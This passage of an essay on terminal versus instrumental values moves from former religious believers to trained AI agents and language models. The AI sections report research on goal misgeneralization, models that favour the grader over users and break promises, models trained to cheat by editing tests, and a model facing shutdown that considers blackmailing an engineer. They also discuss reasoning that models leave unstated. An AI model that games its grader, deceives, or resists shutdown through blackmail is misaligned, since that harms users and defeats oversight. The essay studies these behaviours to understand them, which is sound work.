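The science writer Emma Young (2020) notes in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* that the first two studies asked about religion at the start, which may have reminded believers and former believers of the generosity their religion encouraged. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely to have mattered, because participants answered so many other questions. The New Zealand data avoid this problem but have another. Some volunteers who keep their faith also stop volunteering each year, so one would want to compare them with those who lost their faith to know whether losing it made people stop.

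The intermediate average for former believers doesn't show that half of each person's values survived the loss of God. Suppose believers average 10 on generosity, people who never believed average 4, and former believers average 7. Every former believer might have dropped to 7. Or half might have stayed at 10 because they always cared about the people they helped, while the other half dropped to 4 because they had only wanted to please God. The argument about means and ends would fit the second possibility perfectly but would be hard to reconcile with the first.

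People who leave a religion may also keep some of its beliefs. Someone can stop calling herself a Catholic because of a scandal and still believe in God, in which case she hasn't given up any proposition about the world. Others may give up a belief less completely than they think. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) report in *To Hell With the Devil* that negative religious beliefs can linger too, and in other experiments atheists have been reluctant to sell their souls, even though they say they don't have souls. A former believer who still has some fear of hell has an instrumental reason to behave well.

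Even where the belief has gone completely, former believers might resemble believers for several reasons. They may have habits that started in church, or religious friends and relatives who still ask them to help at the food bank. Religion Unplugged's *Religion Shapes Morals Even For Those Who Are Not Religious*, by researchers who study this residue, lists both habits and social ties among the ways religion shapes morals. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren found that people who have left a religion like religious products more than people who were never religious, and according to the paper's title, ritual and community influence this preference. Many former believers also had other reasons for kindness all along, since hungry people need food whether or not God exists. And some may still value what they once saw as signs of God's favour,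 as Agent Two did with health when she merged her worlds. All four explanations predict that former believers will fall somewhere between believers and people who never believed.

Researchers could separate some of them by questioning religious volunteers before any lose their faith. They could ask whether the volunteers would still want to help if God were indifferent to it, and whether they would go on if their friends stopped. In a survey that follows thousands of people for years, some volunteers will later lose their faith. If those who said they would help anyway continue and those who helped only for God's sake stop, that would be good evidence that people keep means and ends apart. If both groups continue at the same rate after moving to a new town, away from old friends and routines, then either the volunteers didn't know why they were helping or their reasons had since changed.

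## Do trained AI systems have separate terminal and instrumental values?

Even a complete record of an AI system's training doesn't settle what the system came to value. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and a scoring rule gives it numbers called rewards. The training process adjusts the program so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Programmers can store every situation, action and reward, which is a far better record than any psychologist has of a volunteer's past. But if a rewarded outcome always requires a certain step, a program that takes the step as a means and one that pursues it for its own sake can earn the same rewards.

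### Keys and chests

Two hypothetical agents play in a maze containing keys and locked chests, where opening a chest uses up one key. The opener values each chest it opens at 1 point and keys at 0. The collector values each key it picks up and each chest it opens at 0.5 points. The opener wants keys only to open chests, while the collector wants both keys and opened chests for their own sakes.

If an agent picks up K keys and opens C chests, the opener's total is C. The collector's total is:

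0.5 × K + 0.5 × C = C + 0.5 × (K − C)

Each chest uses up a key, so K − C is the number of keys left over, and the agents' totals differ only by half a point for each spare key. In a level with 5 keys and 10 chests, both agents do best by using every key, and they end with 5 points each. Their totals differ when keys are plentiful or when chests open without keys.

| Level | Opener | Collector |
|---|---|---|
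| 5 keys, 10 locked chests | Uses all 5 keys | Uses all 5 keys |
| 10 keys, 5 locked chests | Opens 5 chests and ignores the spare keys | Opens 5 chests and takes the spare keys too |
| 5 keys, 10 unlocked chests | Opens 10 chests and ignores the keys | Opens 10 chests and takes the keys too |

The difference is larger if time is short. Suppose an agent in the second level only has time to pick up a key or open a chest eight times in total. The opener takes four keys and opens four chests. The collector gets 4 points for doing that, but it gets the same 4 points for picking up eight keys and opening nothing.

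If programmers reward an agent for chests and train it only on levels like the first, they could end up with either the opener or the collector. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh found two reasons why more than one reward may fit the same behaviour. Some changes to the rewards, such as doubling them all, don't change how courses of action rank. In other cases, the behaviour is the best possible under two sets of rewards that would call for different behaviour in other environments. The opener and the collector are an example of the second, and a level with spare keys is enough to tell them apart.

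No level would distinguish the opener from an agent that gets part of its reward early. Suppose this agent gets 1 point for each chest and 0.5 for each key it picks up, but loses the 0.5 when it uses the key or finishes the level with the key unspent. Its final total always equals the number of chests it opened. (Programmers use early rewards like this, called reward shaping, to give a learning agent earlier feedback.) It would be misleading to say that this agent wants keys for themselves, even though it scores points for picking them up. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes terminal value as goodness that would "stand on its own no matter what happened later". The early reward doesn't stand on its own, because the agent always loses it later.

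Arbital also warns against adding instrumental values together. To someone opening a chest, the key and the chest are each worth 1 point, but getting both is still worth only 1.

### What agents trained on the game did

Langosco and colleagues built a version of this game, following a 2019 suggestion by Barnett. They trained a neural network whose only input was the picture on the screen, and they rewarded it only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

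In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although only half the keys were useful. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but seems to pursue the wrong goal. They suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because collecting keys and opening chests went together in training, and it came across keys more often than it could open chests.

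The agent may not have wanted to have keys. The screen also displayed the keys it was carrying, in the top right corner, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of a level trying to reach those, with chests still unopened. An agent that wanted to have keys would gain nothing by chasing the ones it had. It may simply have learned to move towards anything that looked like a key, in which case it was closer to a rat pressing a lever out of habit than to a physician who loves the vital force. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This describes what the agent did, but doesn't settle whether it wanted to have keys or had only learned to move towards them.

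Later work has concentrated on making the training levels more informative. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same pair of goals and examines which levels distinguish them. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also wants keys collects them a little too early but still goes on to open chests, so its behaviour is nearly right. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it usually makes long detours for keys and reaches the chests late. The agent's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score, is almost zero in the first kind of level but much larger in the second, where training therefore has an error to correct.

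Even a few informative levels can help. In CoinRun, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

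None of these changes eliminates a proposition. The test levels contain the same kinds of thing as the training levels, in different numbers or places. The nearest case is a maze in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes had no yellow lines, only a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding trials in which the red line was in its way, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. So after losing the thing it was trained to seek, the agent did have a successor, which it chose by colour rather than shape. Its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, much as the pilgrim's years of guarding the cloth didn't determine which proposition about the cloth she valued. But the agent had not discovered that there are no yellow lines at all, since they were missing only from the test mazes.

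### One goal with subgoals, or many influences?

Writers on AI have often imagined a system with an explicit goal, stored in one place, and a planner that works out subgoals from it. Such a system would keep its terminal and instrumental values separate. If chests stopped needing keys, it would recalculate and ignore the keys, as Yudkowsky's small decision system would do with penicillin.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that in an agent of this kind, terminal and instrumental goals differ in more than their origin. Their example is someone whose only goal is to bake a cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker has lost nothing. But if the baker first has to buy cocoa, wrecking the oven on the way to the shop would ruin the plan, because the cocoa is useful only if there is an oven to bake with. The rest of the plan therefore limits how an agent can pursue an instrumental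 goal, whereas an agent's only terminal goal has no such limits.

This suggests that we can tell an agent's means from its ends by watching what it protects. An agent that collected keys in order to open chests would leave itself enough time to open them. The agent that spent the rest of the level trying to reach pictures of keys didn't leave time for the chests, so it wasn't treating keys as a means, at least not competently. The test is less useful for an agent with several terminal goals, because each goal gives it a reason to limit its pursuit of the others. A physician who loved both the vital force and her garden wouldn't dig up the garden for tonic ingredients, but this wouldn't show that she valued the vital force as a means to gardening.

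Shard theory gives a quite different account of how values form. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it for human values, drawing on reinforcement learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a researcher, describes a value as an influence on decisions that rewarding events build up and particular contexts activate. For example, when someone finds a friend's smile rewarding, this strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form an influence that becomes active when there is a chance to see friends.

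If a game-playing agent learned in the same way, seeing a key might activate a tendency to pursue keys, which formed because keys used to come before rewards. This tendency would be neither clearly instrumental nor clearly terminal, like the stored value that kept the physician reaching for the tonic. The agent might pursue useless keys when it saw them but do nothing to bring about more keys when none was in view.

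Langosco and colleagues found some evidence for a divided agent in CoinRun. Their training method uses a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions by the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor kept going right, through the wall and away from the positions the critic rated highest, all 114 times it reached the wall.

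The critic suggests that the agent valued being at the wall, while the agent's movements suggest that it valued going right. Neither goal seems to be a subgoal of the other. This fits shard theory better than it fits an explicit goal, though a small network trained on one video game may be a poor guide to systems that can write out a plan and follow it.

The two accounts also differ on what happens when a valued proposition is eliminated. A planner with the explicit goal of opening chests would lose nothing by giving up a false theory about keys. A system made of many influences wouldn't have to reassign the value of keys, because the influence favoring them would stop operating once nothing in the system's model of the world activated it. The other influences would continue, as they do for the mixed agent when she rules out the vital force. The yellow gem example shows how this could go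 wrong, since something else in the new model may share enough features with the old object to activate the influence by accident.

### Asking a language model what it prefers

Language models learn from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning, and unlike game-playing agents, they can be asked what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single utility function could explain the choices that models make across many scenarios. It finds that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and treats this as a sign that they have value systems of their own and aren't merely repeating opinions.

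Agents One and Two both had coherent preferences, so we can't tell means from ends by coherence alone. We can learn more by comparing an agent's preferences with her beliefs. On the physicians' old probabilities, if she values the vital force only because of health, her preference for the vital force should be 0.6 times as large as her preference for health. If she values health only because of the vital force, her preference for health should be 0.625 times as large as her preference for the vital force. The table shows both calculations for all three agents, using their desirabilities before the discovery.

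| Agent | Points by which she prefers a strong vital force | Points that health would explain | Points by which she prefers health | Points that the vital force would explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent One | 6 | 6 | 10 | 3.75 |
| Agent Two | 10 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Mixed agent | 8.4 | 4.65 | 7.75 | 5.25 |

The figures match for the two derived preferences, Agent One's for the vital force and Agent Two's for health. They don't match for either preference of the mixed agent, who wants both things for their own sake. Unlike the earlier test for a pure means, this comparison doesn't require anyone to imagine a healthy patient with a weak vital force. A researcher could ask a language model how much it prefers one outcome to another and how likely it thinks each is to lead to the other, then do the same multiplication.

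This would be evidence about the model's values only if its answers express them. People have written a lot about wanting money for what it will buy, so a model could give answers with exactly the right proportions by predicting well what people say. Coherent answers wouldn't rule this out, because a good novelist can answer questions consistently as a miser without being one.

Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour depends on which character it takes itself to be. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in fictional situations where an AI could pursue its goal by unethical means. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another test, models trained on documents about Claude's values answered questions about those values differently depending on whether they were asked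 what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Preferences gathered under one name may therefore describe that character better than they describe the system. These studies also cover only things the model can still describe, so they don't test what happens when it loses one of them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experimenters test a rat by changing what it believes or likes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a similar test on language models.

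During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work. A model that tries to do what its users want will usually score well, and so will one that tries to do what the grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the users want, just as the opener and the collector do when keys are scarce. Højmark and colleagues call behaviour "reward-seeking" when it depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

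To measure this, the researchers changed the model's belief about what graders prefer. A capable model might recognise a statement in its prompt about the grader's preferences as a test, so they trained it further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of documents. In the first set, graders preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users preferred ordinary loops. The second set reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used more comprehensions than the second, the model was siding with the grader over its users.

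They described two parties with opposing preferences because describing only one had given misleading results. In an early trial, they gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which European law favoured comprehensions. The model started to use comprehensions, as though it cared about European law, but its written reasoning showed it had inferred that the leadership must endorse the law. For this model the law was a sign of what it was trying to achieve, as the saint's touch was for the pilgrim who hoped her family would prosper. Saying that the leadership wants the opposite prevents that inference.

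Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method mostly identified the right party. For example, on short programming tasks the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of the four kinds of task.

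They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. Their behavior changed much less when the conflict was between users, leadership and the law. This makes it less likely that the later snapshots had simply become more responsive to documents about anybody's preferences.

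The researchers also tested honesty because it matters more than quotation marks or loops. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped what each favored. The table shows the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

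| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader changes how often it breaks promises by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The late snapshot seems to keep promises in this task largely to please the grader. If it valued keeping promises for its own sake, it would probably keep many more of them when it believed the grader didn't care. The gap is more informative than the percentages, because the documents discuss honesty at length and may have made the model more honest regardless of how they described the grader. The early snapshot broke promises much less often under either belief than it did before it saw any documents.

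The experiment indicates that the model values honesty instrumentally but leaves open what it values terminally. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek the grader's approval for itself or to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding changes to that objective in training. Their measure counts both as reward-seeking. Separating them would require convincing the model that the grader's approval no longer affected anything else. A model that wanted approval only for its effects should then stop wanting it.

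It would be reasonable to believe this result about o3 but remain undecided about language models in general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. That was a project for a training course, and Højmark and colleagues warn that their method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so the failure may mean only that the documents didn't change the model's behaviour. But their own claim that reward-seeking grows is based on just one production training run.

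Their other evidence comes from models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, appears to have learned something broader than a trick for passing tests.

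More varied training may not help here as it did with coins. A level with spare keys lowers the collector's score, but a model that correctly works out what its grader will reward scores well in any environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If so, varied training could reduce one confusion between means and ends while encouraging another.

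Højmark and colleagues changed the grader's preferences but left the grader in the model's picture of the world, so they didn't eliminate a proposition either. They do discuss what might happen with no grader at all, when they say the approval a reward-seeker was tracking is undefined. That is close to Agent Two's position. If the model valued only approval, ruling out the grader leaves it with no preference between honest and dishonest work. If it valued approval as a means to another objective, it keeps that objective, but honesty no longer serves it. An outside observer might see the same loss of honesty in both cases, even though only the first model would have lost what it valued terminally.

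Invented documents would also allow a more direct test of elimination. Højmark and colleagues made up a European "Digital Code Clarity Act" so convincingly that models acted on it. Researchers could train one model to care about such a law for its own sake and another to care about it only because it protects users, then teach both that the law never passed. They would know what each model had valued beforehand, which we usually don't know about a person who loses a belief.

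### Stating a reason and acting on it

A language model can also explain its actions, often in reasoning it writes before acting. In one transcript from Kutasov and colleagues' tests, a model about to be shut down writes that its main goal is to serve American interests and that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so. It then considers blackmailing the engineer responsible. As written, the reasoning presents survival as a means of serving American interests.

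The model's explanation doesn't establish that survival really was a means for it. If its behaviour depended on the reason it gave, it should be much less inclined to resist when told that its replacement would serve the same goal equally well. If it resisted just as much, the explanation would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model may have been continuing the sort of story in which threatened AIs fight back. They think it fell back on expectations learned from text, including science fiction, where safety training had left gaps.

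Reasons can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its explanation. Højmark and colleagues report that, in their tests of reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is good evidence that the behaviour depended on the representation. Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to removing something from a model's picture of the world. But the researchers made it harder for the model to take the grader into account, which is more like making someone forget the grader than convincing them that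 there isn't one.

Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of language models at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning internally, researchers who want to know what a value depends on will have to rely more on interventions and less on what a model writes.

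Teaching reasons does seem to change behaviour, though. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in situations involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant turned down similar opportunities to act unethically, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant made the same choice but also discussed the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3%.

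The researchers also tried training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant itself was never tempted. About 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) of these examples brought the rate down to about 1%, while examples of temptation took about 85 million tokens to do the same. When the researchers left out the final step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

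One explanation is that a model trained on refusals alone learns to refuse in familiar kinds of scenes, while a model trained on reasons learns something it can use to work out what to do in other scenes. On that view, the second model's refusals are derived from more general values, much as Agent One's wish for a strong vital force was derived from her wish for health. Alternatively, reading thoughtful discussions of ethics might strengthen the model's tendency to play a decent character, without making any particular refusal depend on any particular reason. Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

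Combining their approach with Højmark and colleagues' would give a better test. Suppose a model refuses to alter a safety log and explains that inspectors rely on it. Researchers could use documents to convince the model that inspectors now rely on a separate automatic record and never look at the log. If the model became more willing to alter the log, its refusal had depended at least partly on the inspectors. If it still refused, it might have an unstated reason, such as a dislike of falsifying records, or the refusal might not depend on reasons at all. Researchers would then have to change the next belief and test again, as with the believer whose reasons lead from ritual to grace to salvation.

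The answer may also vary between situations. Training Claude directly on scenes resembling the tests improved its test results but barely improved its behaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on principles and varied examples. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

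That is easier to explain if a model has many context-specific values than if it applies one set of goals everywhere. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks. A model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but think about graders when writing code, where its training involved more of them. Honesty could then be a means when it writes code and an end in conversation. If the model came to believe that there were no graders, it might stop being honest when writing code but remain honest in conversation.
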